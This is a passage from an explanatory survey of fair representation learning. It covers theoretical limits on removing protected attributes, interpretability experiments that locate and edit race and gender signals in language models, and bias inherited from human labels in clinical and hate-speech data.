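Elazar and Goldberg's mistaken claim that guarding an attribute secures equality of odds in balanced data rests on a proof in their appendix. Suppose half the men and half the women are qualified. Let a and b be the shares of qualified and unqualified men that a classifier accepts, and a′ and b′ the corresponding shares of women. If gender is guarded against every possible classifier, the disparity is zero, so

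½a + ½b = ½a′ + ½b′, and therefore a − a′ = b′ − b

Any advantage for qualified men comes with an equal advantage for unqualified women. Equality of odds requires both advantages to be zero, but the equation doesn't force them to be. The appendix concludes that they are zero by citing demographic parity a second time, which adds nothing. Its claim about equality of opportunity, which compares only the qualified, relies on the same step.

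The number in the earlier counterexample, which is 1 for qualified men and unqualified women and 0 for everyone else, is the XOR of the label and the group. It makes the failure as large as possible, because both sides of the equation equal 1 for a classifier that accepts everyone whose number is 1.

The missing assumption is that the representation must be independent of gender *among people with the same label*. Madras and colleagues prove a limit for equality of odds under this stricter test, using an adversary that receives the label as well as the representation. The gap between men's and women's acceptance rates among the qualified, plus the same gap among the unqualified, can't exceed the sum of the total variation distances between men's and women's representations within each group. For the XOR number, a probe given the label can identify a person's gender every time. Both distances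 are therefore 1, and the limit allows the largest possible gap in both groups. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) is more careful than the appendix, and notes that its method for reducing disparity can't be said to reduce violations of equality of odds.

The XOR number is artificial, since by itself it gives no help in finding qualified people. A more realistic failure could come from an encoder that handles one dialect better than another. Suppose its representation is a single number, and a classifier accepts everyone with a 1:

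| | Qualified, accepted | Unqualified, accepted | All accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Group B | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

No probe can predict group from the classifier's output with more than 50% accuracy, because half of each group gets a 1. But the classifier classifies 90% of group A correctly and only 60% of group B. A probe restricted to qualified people would reach 65% and reveal this disparity, which is a reason to test qualified and unqualified people separately.

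In balanced data, a representation that is guarded within each label is also guarded overall, but it may not be if the groups differ in the share of people who are qualified. The earlier Screener A, which accepted exactly the qualified 60% of men and 40% of women, satisfied equality of odds, yet someone could guess gender correctly 60% of the time from its decisions alone. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) proves that a classifier with equality of odds never has a larger disparity than a perfectly accurate classifier, whose disparity here would be 20 points.

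Decisions therefore cannot be accurate for both of these groups without some leakage. If d = 0, the screener accepts equal shares of men and women. Because 60% of one group and 40% of the other are qualified, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

### Structured leakage

The total variation limit says how large a disparity can be at most. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, work from the other side and ask how large a disparity some use of a representation is certain to produce. They define *structured leakage* at level r to mean that position along some direction in the representation has a correlation of at least r with the protected attribute. If the attribute has two values, a share p of people have one of them, and the correlation is exactly r, then the groups' average positions along that direction differ by

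|r| σ / √(p(1 − p))

where σ is the standard deviation along the direction. For groups of equal size this is 2|r|σ, so a correlation of 0.80 puts the averages 1.6 standard deviations apart. The formula follows directly from the definition of correlation.

If a screener used position along this direction as its score, the groups' average scores would differ by that much. The theorem covers only this kind of worst case, and a screener that scored people along another direction might have no gap. Bingham and colleagues write in their discussion that any later use of such a representation inherits the dependence, but they haven't proved this.

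Contrary to what they state, a threshold along the direction can select the same share of each group even when position is correlated with group membership. Suppose half the men are at 0 and half at 10, while half the women are at 4 and half at 7. The averages are 5 and 5.5, so position is correlated with gender, but a threshold of 5 selects half of each group.

The experiments used survey and census tables instead of text. In one, Bingham and colleagues took answers to 22 questions about ethics from the World Values Survey, left out the respondents' ages, and trained a self-organising map, a method that places similar records near each other on a grid. One axis of the map had a rank correlation with age of 0.52 to 0.85 in five countries. Five standard methods of compressing the same data reached at most 0.44, even with the best direction chosen for each. So a method that never receives an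 attribute can still arrange people by it. The figure of 1.6 standard deviations doesn't apply directly to these results, because it is for an attribute with two values. Dividing the respondents into younger and older halves would usually weaken the correlation and shrink the gap.

### No guarantee for every population

The distance d depends on both the representation and the population. Suppose a representation records only whether an applicant has a degree. It contains no information about gender in a city where half the men and half the women have degrees. If 70% of men and 30% of women have them instead, a screener that requires a degree has a gender disparity of 40 percentage points.

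Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that this problem is general. Take any screener that doesn't give everyone the same answer, and any division of people into two groups. The proof has two steps:

1. There must be some type of person in one group whom the screener accepts and some type in the other group whom it rejects. (If it treats everyone in one group alike, somebody in the other group must get the opposite answer.)
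2. Imagine a population in which half the people are of the accepted type and half are of the rejected type. The screener accepts all of one group and none of the other.

Any representation that distinguishes between people at all allows such a screener, so no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population.

The proof uses a highly unrealistic population, and the theorem doesn't rule out a guarantee for populations similar to the one tested. If the distribution of representations within each group shifts by at most 0.05 in total variation, the limit on disparity rises by at most 0.10. But an employer advertising a different job may attract very different applicants, for whom the original test of the representation may be of little use.

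Lechner and colleagues also show that equality of odds is hard to guarantee for several tasks even when the population stays the same. Suppose a representation allows perfect prediction both of who will repay a loan and of who suits a job. A lender could then approve loans according to who suits the job. To rule out unfairness from every such misuse, the share of people who would repay must be the same in both groups, and so must the share who suit the job. (Tasks with identical or exactly opposite answers are exceptions.)

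A representation can still improve fairness on tasks it was not designed for. Madras and colleagues trained one on health insurance records against an adversary that predicted whether patients were over 70, then used it to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. Of the five approaches they compared, theirs came closest to equality of odds on seven of the ten. For one condition, the sum of the gaps between age groups in false positive and false negative rates fell from 0.419 to 0.199, but for another it fell only from 0.510 to 0.439. These are improvements on average in one population, and they do not guarantee fairness.

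Checking features one at a time doesn't guarantee fairness either. Lechner and colleagues prove that two features can each be perfectly fair alone and as unfair as possible together. For demographic parity, one feature could be a coin flip, and the other could be the same flip for men and the reverse for women. Each feature is 1 for half the men and half the women, but comparing the two reveals everyone's gender.

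For some data, removing all information about an attribute leaves nothing useful. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Changizi and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which this happens. In the simplest case, the data record only whether an applicant attended a certain college, and more women than men did. Any representation that reveals something about attendance then also reveals something about gender.

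Zamani and colleagues allow representations to leak a small amount of information about a person's group, measured as *mutual information*. With two equally sized groups, mutual information is 1 bit when the representation fully reveals which group someone belongs to. A yes-or-no signal that matches a person's group 56% of the time carries only about 0.01 bits, yet a classifier that follows it selects people from one group at a rate 12 percentage points higher than the other.

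In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) call the removal of an attribute *effective* if ordinary training would have encoded it and the modified training does not. They call it *harmless* if the new representation loses nothing that helps with the task. They prove that removal can't be both when the model is tested on the same kind of data as it was trained on. If ordinary training encodes only what helps, any attribute it encodes must help, so removing that attribute loses information useful for the task.

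The proof assumes that a trained network ignores whatever its task doesn't need, and real networks often don't. Removing an attribute that a network encodes but doesn't need might not affect its accuracy, while removing one that improves its predictions will reduce accuracy on similar data. A probe can't distinguish these cases, because it can recover the attribute equally well in both.

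## Experiments on whether models use what they encode

A probe can recover an attribute that the rest of the model ignores, so researchers need an intervention to find out whether the model uses it. Suppose a screener's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation h, written c·h, and gender varies along a direction w of length 1. Deleting that direction gives

h′ = h − (w·h)w

and changes an applicant's score by −(w·h)(c·w). The first factor, w·h, is the applicant's position along the gender direction. If it is 2 for men and −2 for women, a probe can identify everyone's gender. The second factor, c·w, is the weight that the screener gives to that direction. If it is 0, no score changes. If it is 0.5, every man loses a point and every woman gains one. Probe accuracy is the same in both cases.

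A language model has many nonlinear layers, so researchers can't look up its equivalent of c·w. Instead, they edit the representation, run the remaining layers and compare the outputs, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did in their steering experiment. Almost any edit can disturb a model, so a good experiment also includes a control, such as an edit of the same size in a random direction.

### Removing the information

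Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by deleting it:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representation.
2. Delete the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the edited representations to the rest of the model and measure how its predictions change.
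5. Delete the same number of random directions from the original representations and compare the damage.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion. The properties were grammatical, not demographic, but the results show how much the properties a model encodes can differ from those it uses.

| Property | Always guessing the commonest label | Probe | Words predicted after deleting the property | Words predicted after deleting random directions |
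|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but deleting that information did no harm. Deleting part-of-speech information did much more damage than deleting random directions. The comparison is less informative for grammatical relations, because the method deleted 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage.

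In these tests BERT could see the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid the words, deleting the directions that encode the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a word from context. Whether a model uses a property can depend on the task, even at the same layer.

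Amnesic probing also has a blind spot. It deletes only what a linear probe can find, and later nonlinear layers might use what remains.

### Swapping in another person's information

Researchers can also replace an attribute instead of deleting it, a technique called *activation patching*. Activations are the numbers a network computes at a given layer.

1. Run the model on a source text, such as "The patient is Male", and save the activations at one layer and token.
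2. Start a second run on a target text, such as a request to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis.
3. At the chosen layer and token, overwrite the activations with the saved ones and let the later layers continue.
4. Compare the output with that of an unedited run.

Repeating the swap at every layer and token shows where it has the most effect. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used this method on the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. When asked to invent patients, the model made 98% of sarcoidosis patients and 94% of multiple sclerosis patients women. The real shares in the United States are about 64% and 76%.

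Gender was concentrated in the middle layers. Copying the "Male" activations to the name of the disease at layer 18 had little effect at their original strength, but doubling them made every patient male. Activations from a request about prostate cancer that never mentioned gender also worked. When strengthened further, they changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers. Race was harder to change. It involved both early and middle layers, and copying activations into several neighbouring layers worked better than copying them into one.

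Ahsan and colleagues then tested a clinical judgement, using hospital summaries of 1,000 women with anxiety. They replaced gendered words with "patient" and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with female activations than with male ones, and 8.25 points more often with Black activations than with White ones. Both figures are averages, and the differences varied considerably between the four wordings of the question.

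The model's answers therefore depend on the gender and race information the researchers inserted. The size of the effect is less certain, because they doubled the activations. When they stated the patient's race in words instead, the gap was 4.3 points. The experiment also does not show how often the model would infer race from an unedited note and act on it.

In a second task, the model ranked possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis's rank differed by an average of 0.24 places between male and female patients and 0.08 places between Black and White patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but the researchers generated 500 lists from a single case for each comparison, so the tests don't show whether the differences would hold for other patients.

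Patching also transfers everything that differs between two texts at the chosen place. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), patching between prompts worded in ways typical of women and of men changed the output most in layers 0 to 7, and probes detected the wording best at layer 5. The paper takes this overlap as a sign that the representations found by the probes affect the output. The overlap is suggestive, but the patches could have changed the output through some other difference in wording at the same layers.

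### Finding the part of a representation that carries race

A more selective swap would change an applicant's encoded race without changing the encoded qualifications. Swapping individual neurons often can't do this, because each neuron may carry a mixture of information.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network of two neurons that checks whether two inputs are both true. Each neuron contains some of each input. Copying the first neuron's value from a "true, true" run into a "false, true" run therefore doesn't change the answer to true, as it would if that neuron held only the first input. Rotating the two neurons' values by 20 degrees separates the inputs, and copying the first rotated value then does change the answer.

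Their method, *distributed alignment search*, learns a suitable rotation. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used it to look for race in two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit students or hire workers whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. The search went as follows:

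1. Take a source applicant and a target applicant with different names and qualifications.
2. Run the model on the target's qualifications with the source's name. Its answer is the one that a successful swap should produce.
3. Run the model on the two original applications. Rotate both representations and copy a fixed number of coordinates from the source to the target.
4. Undo the rotation, let the model finish, and adjust the rotation so that the answer matches the one from step 2 more often.
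5. Measure how often the answers match for new pairs of applicants.

If P is the projection onto the copied coordinates, called the *race subspace*, the edited representation is

h′ = (I − P)h_target + P h_source

For Gemma, up to 85% of the answers matched in admissions and 84% in hiring. For LLaMA the best figure was 72%.

Nguyen and Tan next gave every applicant the average value within the race subspace. Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, measures how much the model's decisions on identical qualifications vary across four races. In admissions, Gemma had accepted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. Averaging changed these rates to 58% and 63%, and the bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8. Telling the model not to discriminate had raised the score to 19.6.

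The subspace worked much less well when the task changed. The table gives Gemma's results with the subspace learned from admissions.

| Task | Bias before averaging | Bias after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, original prompt | 13.5 | 5.8 | 55% | 60% |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 66% | 70% |
| Admissions, details in a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 41% | 4% |
| Admissions, race stated instead of a name | 22.3 | 4.8 | 54% | 74% |

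With the bulleted list, the bias score fell because Gemma rejected almost everyone. When race was stated, averaging the entire representation reduced the bias about as much as averaging the race subspace. Nguyen and Tan count hiring as a success, but deleting a random subspace also lowered the hiring bias score, to 4.0, with 71% of applicants accepted.

Stating race also reversed the bias. Gemma favoured White names, but when the prompt gave the applicant's race, it accepted only 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% of Black and 68% of Asian applicants. That result would be hard to reconcile with a single fixed "race representation" that affects decisions the same way whether race is stated or implied by a name.

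The term "race subspace" may also be too specific. The answers in step 2 come from swapping the whole name, so the subspace could include gender, class or anything else the model infers from a name. It is also large, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Nguyen and Tan looked for prompts on which the models showed bias because they wanted to study its mechanism, so their figures are not estimates of how biased the models usually are.

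### From cues in conversation to film recommendations

In their main experiments, Nguyen and Tan used a name to signal an applicant's race. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied subtler cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang "no cap". They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4.

For each of 50 scenarios, GPT-4o wrote a conversation in which a user makes five remarks and then asks for five films. One version contained cues to the user's demographic group, and a matched version covered the same topics with neutral remarks. Across nine conditions, the cues suggested that the user was Black, Asian or White, male or female, or in one of four age groups.

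Yan and colleagues measured the change in recommendations in two ways. They compared the plot summaries of the two lists of films, and they counted how many more films GPT-4o labeled as associated with the group in the cued list than in the other list. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o's labels for 93% of films on race, 83% on gender and 63% on age.

Cues significantly changed at least one measure in seven of the nine conditions for Llama, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, six for Mistral and four for Qwen3-8B. Cues that the user was Black or a child affected every model, while cues that the user was White had no significant effect on any. This may be because the models' default recommendations already suit the users those cues suggest. That would fit Holmov and colleagues' finding that the average user representation was European, but the film study doesn't test this explanation.

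To find the layers involved, Yan and colleagues patched activations from the cued conversation into the neutral one at the last token. They ranked layers by how far this moved the probabilities for the next token towards those in the cued conversation. At the ten highest-ranked layers they then measured

signal = length of (h_cued − h_neutral) / length of h_query

where h_query is the representation of the film request alone. The signal is thus the size of the internal change that the cues produce, relative to the representation's normal size.

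In the conditions with strong effects, conversations with a larger signal produced a larger change in films. For Black cues, the correlation between the signal and the number of associated films ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across the five models. The highest correlation in the study, 0.87, was between the signal and the change in plots for Asian cues in Llama. For White cues, the correlations with plots were no higher than 0.34.

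A large signal may come from the topic of the conversation rather than from an inference about the user's race. If someone mentions Kwanzaa, the model may recommend films about Black families because it is continuing the topic, and this would also produce a large internal difference. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations.

### When cues combine

Some conversations contained cues to two attributes, such as race and gender. A weighted sum of the internal changes for each attribute reproduced the combined change better than either change alone, but it left 30% to 42% of the combined change's length unexplained.

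In the three models for which Yan and colleagues report this comparison, using both cues together changed the film plots 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes from each cue alone. Part of this shortfall may come from the measure. Two lists of films can differ for reasons unrelated to demographics, and adding two distances counts that background difference twice. For example, if irrelevant differences in wording move the recommendations by 0.1 and each cue moves them by a further 0.1, each cue alone gives a distance of 0.2, for a sum of 0.4. Both cues together give 0.3, which is 25% less than the sum even though the effects of the cues add up exactly.

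A separate test on the film labels corrected for this background and found almost no departure from addition. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence that the models combine cues other than by adding them.

### Removing the signal

The last experiment tested whether the signal causes the recommendations. For Llama, Mistral and Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues averaged the internal changes for one attribute to get a direction v, then edited the representations while the model wrote its answer:

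h′ = h − α(v·h)v

At α = 1, this deletes the direction. In 11 of 18 combinations of model and attributes, deletion significantly moved the film plots away from those the cue had produced. The number of associated films fell significantly in only three combinations.

Stronger edits had larger effects. Editing the race direction in Qwen3-8B at α = 5 lowered the share of race-associated films by 9 to 13 percentage points. An edit this strong reverses the representation's component along v and quadruples its size, rather than just removing it, so some of the effect may come from pushing the model away from the group's films.

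The edit matched or beat an instruction to ignore demographics in 16 of the 18 cases when judged by film plots. In Mistral, the instruction sometimes moved the films closer to the stereotype. When judged by film labels, the edit's advantage was smaller, and in Llama the instruction did better in four of six cases. These comparisons favour the edit because its best strength was chosen separately for each combination after seeing the results.

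Removing one attribute sometimes had little effect on another. In Mistral, removing gender lowered the share of gender-associated films by 17 points but barely changed the share of race-associated films. In Qwen3-8B, however, removing race also removed much of the effect of age. The edits did little harm to general performance, lowering scores on a test of school and college subjects by at most 2.8 points.

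### Neurons that respond to race and ethnicity

Researchers can also intervene on single neurons. *Tracing the Latent Threads* searches three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for neurons whose output lies close to the race directions found by probes. The models had to name a patient's race from a sentence in a clinical note that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian.

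The researchers reversed and amplified the output of the neurons linked to each model's most common error. Reversing neurons that respond to explicit racial terms eliminated that error among the patients previously misclassified. About 80% of Llama's answers for these patients became correct, as did 75% of Mistral's and all of Qwen's. Reversing neurons that respond to countries and languages had less effect, even though those neurons had been more active in Llama, so high activity was a poor guide to causal importance.

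This test is favourable because it includes only patients the model had already misclassified. Suppressing "Asian" will correct the model's answers for some White patients because it leaves two options instead of three, and it might make the model wrong about Asian patients. The study also didn't examine treatment decisions, which are a different task from naming someone's race.

### Equal decisions with a usable signal inside

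An intervention can show that a signal could change a decision even when it normally doesn't. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. The model approved 27.3% of the applications with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, and these favored White and Black names almost equally often.

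The average internal difference between the paired applications nevertheless grew in later layers. When Tripathy and Buckmann added 40 times that difference to the middle layers for 32 approved applicants with White names, almost all the approvals became denials. Making the opposite edit for rejected applicants with Black names rarely produced approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, the edits instead worked best on applicants with Black names.

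These edits were very large. The original difference was about 1% of the size of the representation, so multiplying it by 40 changes the representation by about 40%. Control edits, which used differences between names from the same racial group, had much less effect. But those differences were smaller to begin with, so the same multiplier produced smaller edits.

More ordinary changes to the prompt could also create a disparity, so a model that makes equal decisions under one prompt may not do so under another. Another language model searched for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names, and one prompt it found produced approval rates of 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names. That prompt didn't mention race, but it did include an instruction to consider the applicant's name.

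### How interventions can mislead

An edit may create a representation that no real text would produce. Suppose a model's natural representations all lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that such cases arise for almost any shape. They also found similar departures from natural representations with three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that ordinary text never would. The decision then changes for reasons that don't apply in normal use. This concern is greatest for edits that multiply a signal by 5 or 40.

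Deleting an attribute can also delete information that correlates with it. If most of the nurses in the data are women, a direction that separates women from men may carry some information about nursing experience, and removing it could change hiring decisions because that information is lost. Elazar and colleagues checked for such losses by giving the deleted property back to the model and retraining its last step. Word prediction recovered fully for most properties, but it reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the deletion had removed other information too.

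Random edits are not a sufficient control. In Nguyen and Tan's original tasks, deleting a random subspace made Gemma reject every applicant, so it was easy to do better than that control. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) describes a more careful comparison for patching. The researchers insert activations from the intended group, activations from two other groups of the same type, and a shuffled version with the same numbers in a different order. If the shuffled version changes the answer just as much, the patch is probably only disrupting the model. If the other groups' activations change it just as much, the effect isn't specific to the intended group.

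A model may use an attribute even if removing it from one part of the model changes nothing, because other parts can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, which passes information between tokens, another layer increased its effect to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. Removing gender from one part of a screener might therefore leave its decisions almost unchanged even though that part normally influences them.

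The models in the demographic experiments are also small, with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't edit the internal representations of the leading commercial chatbots, so they have to rely on open models. Extrapolating from these is risky because results differ even between models of similar size. Gemma-3-12B responded most strongly to edits for one racial group, and Qwen2.5-14B to edits for another. Removing race information left gender information intact in Llama, but in Qwen3-8B it also removed age information.

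## Classifiers trained on past human decisions

A classifier's training labels largely determine whether it learns to use the demographic information in a text. If doctors have treated White patients more often than equally ill Black patients, a model trained to predict their decisions will make fewer errors by using signs of race. Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment classifier likewise became more accurate on a set of tweets in which race helped to predict the label.

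### Race in nursing notes

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested whether nursing notes reveal a patient's race even after explicit mentions of it are removed. They used notes on about 28,000 patients at a hospital in Boston and 30,000 at one in New York, all of whom had described themselves as Black or White. They deleted words that name a race, such as "Caucasian", and in the New York notes they also deleted neighbourhoods and area codes that could reveal it. Then they trained classifiers to predict race from the remaining text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best classifier scored 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

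Some of the cues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common among Black patients. Other cues may reflect what nurses notice or choose to write down. The words "reddened", "pale" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was White, possibly because nurses are more likely to miss these signs on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. Deleting the 25 words most predictive of each race lowered the Boston score only to 0.73.

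Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the Boston notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. The researchers conclude that doctors supervising a model probably couldn't tell whether it was relying on race.

The comparison between physicians and models favors the models. The ten notes included four that a model had classified correctly, four that it had classified incorrectly and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model would also have scored about 50% on them. The best classifier also used all of a patient's notes, about 24 on average in Boston, while the physicians judged one note at a time.

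To find out what a model would do with this information, the researchers combined real notes with invented treatment decisions. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly assigned half of them a condition that called for treatment, such as acute pain. In the invented decisions, White patients with the condition were treated more often than Black patients with it, for example 80% compared with 70%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict treatment from the words in the notes and whether the patient had the condition, without giving it the patient's race.

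Averaged over 100 runs, a 10-point racial gap in the training data produced a 3-point gap in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced a gap of nearly 10 points. Treatment depended only on the condition and the patient's race, so the notes could help predict treatment only by revealing race. The gap in recommendations must therefore have come from words that correlate with race.

### Why the gap shrinks

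Adam and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks because models predict race imperfectly. An idealised model, not part of their study, shows how this could work.

Among patients with the condition, let t_W be the share of White patients who received treatment and t_B the share of Black patients. Let q(x) be the probability that a patient with notes x is White. Since the notes matter only through race, the best prediction is

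P(treated | x) = q(x) × t_W + (1 − q(x)) × t_B = t_B + (t_W − t_B) × q(x)

Averaging this over White patients, then over Black patients, and subtracting gives

output gap = (t_W − t_B) × (average q among White patients − average q among Black patients)

The output gap is the training gap multiplied by the difference between the two groups' average predicted probability of being White. This difference would be 1 if race could be predicted perfectly from the notes, in which case the model would reproduce the whole training gap, and 0 if the notes contained no information about race. Suppose the average predicted probability is 65% for White patients and 35% for Black patients. The difference is then 0.3, so a training gap of 10 points produces an output gap of 3, and a training gap of 30 produces one of 9, close to the results of the simulation.

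The Boston classifier's score of 0.83 is roughly consistent with this. If the log odds that a patient is White follow a bell curve of the same width in each group, a score of 0.83 implies a difference of about 0.33. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the simulation used a simpler model and far fewer patients than the Boston classifier.

The formula applies when the model recommends treatment in proportion to the predicted probabilities. A hospital might instead treat everyone whose probability is above 50%. If the treatment rates are 80% and 70%, every patient with the condition has a predicted probability from 70% to 80%, so the model recommends treatment for all of them and the gap disappears.

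With treatment rates of 60% and 40%, however, the model recommends treatment only for patients whose notes suggest they are more likely to be White than Black. If the notes suggest the correct race for 75% of each group, the model recommends treatment for 75% of White patients and 25% of Black patients. A model that predicts race imperfectly can therefore widen the gap in the decisions it was trained on, in this case from 20 percentage points to 50, the largest gap possible when the best probe is 75% accurate.

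### Predicting decisions or outcomes

Amazon's recruiting tool and the simulated treatment model both learned from people's past decisions. A model can also learn from the outcomes of such decisions, such as how well new employees performed. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove that training on outcomes can reverse a bias instead of reproducing it. Their main example is police searches, where the data show who was carrying contraband only among the people officers searched.

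Suppose half of Black pedestrians and half of White pedestrians behave suspiciously, in ways that officers notice but don't record. In both groups, 40% of the people who behave suspiciously carry contraband, as do 10% of the others, so the overall rate is 25%. Officers search only the suspicious White pedestrians but search every Black pedestrian. The model's predictions then depend on its label and on the people in its training data:

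| What the model predicts | People in the training data | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search | Everyone | 100% | 50% |
| Contraband | Those searched | 25% | 40% |
| Contraband, assuming that people not searched had none | Everyone | 25% | 20% |

A model trained to predict whom police officers search reproduces the officers' bias. A model trained on the results of searches rates Black pedestrians as less risky than White ones, because the Black pedestrians in its data include many the officers had no reason to suspect. The officers' bias returns if the data count everyone they didn't search as innocent.

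The reversal depends on officers using information that is not in the data. It also requires accurate records of the outcome. Those records would be inaccurate if officers fabricated evidence against Black pedestrians or ignored evidence against White ones.

### Three sources of disparity

Suppose a model recommends a treatment for 50% of White patients and 40% of Black patients. There are at least three possible reasons:

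- **Biased labels.** The two groups need the treatment equally often, but doctors gave it to Black patients less often and the model learned to do the same.
- **Relevant differences.** Half of the White patients and 40% of the Black patients need the treatment, and the model identifies them correctly.
- **Unequal error rates.** The groups need the treatment equally often and the labels are correct, but the model overlooks more of the Black patients who need it. It may have had fewer Black patients to learn from, or their notes may describe their symptoms in less detail.

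The recommendation rates are the same in each case, so to tell the cases apart, researchers need a measure of who needs treatment that doesn't come from the doctors whose decisions were used as labels. Such a measure is often unavailable, and a real disparity can have several sources at once.

### Sex and emergency triage

Emergency triage has no such independent standard. Nurses rate each patient's urgency from 1 (needs immediate resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict nurses' decisions at a hospital in Bordeaux. They then had another model rewrite each test record to reverse the patient's sex, leaving the clinical details unchanged.

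The trained model was 1.1 percentage points more likely, on balance, to give the female version of a record a less urgent rank than the male version. The difference was 2.2 points when the researchers repeated the study with American records. They call both effects small and treat them as a reason to investigate further, not as evidence of how nurses behave.

Some edits had larger effects that had little to do with bias against women. When the researchers changed the patient's sex in the written notes but not in the field for sex, the model's ranks became more urgent on balance, by 10 points for men rewritten as women and by 12 for women rewritten as men. The model was probably reacting to the contradiction in the records. The main result is more reliable because it comes from edits that changed both the notes and the field. It also combines both directions of rewriting, so any effect of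 the rewriting itself should largely cancel out.

Training the model on records without explicit signs of sex eliminated the gap. This result was almost inevitable, because the two versions of each record differed only in those signs. The records of real men and women may also contain subtler cues to sex, as the nursing notes did for race.

Even a reliable difference might not come from biased labels. The same symptom can indicate different risks in men and women, so there might be a medical reason for a model to take sex into account.

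### Dialect and offensive language

Models that detect offensive language usually learn from the judgements of paid annotators. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets. Annotators were more likely to label tweets in African-American English "offensive" in one collection (correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35).

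A classifier trained on the first collection flagged as offensive 46.3% of the African-American English tweets that annotators had not considered offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in White-aligned English. These flags contradicted the annotators' labels, so the classifier did more than copy them. Comparing only overall accuracy would hide this disparity, because accuracy was higher for African-American English (94.3%) than for White-aligned English (87.5%). This is probably because most of the African-American English tweets were labeled offensive and the classifier rarely missed those.

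Sap and colleagues also applied their classifiers to other tweets, and those in African-American English were more than twice as likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". When they compared users by self-reported race instead of dialect, the classifier trained on the first collection labelled Black users' tweets "offensive" about 1.5 times as often as White users' tweets. This difference is probably smaller because many Black users write in the dialect only sometimes or never.

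To test the labels, Sap and colleagues had new annotators judge 1,351 tweets. The annotators said that 42.5% of those in African-American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1% when they encouraged annotators to consider the author's likely race. The labels therefore depend on what annotators know about the author, but the experiment can't establish which figure is right. The researchers assume that neither dialect is more toxic on average.

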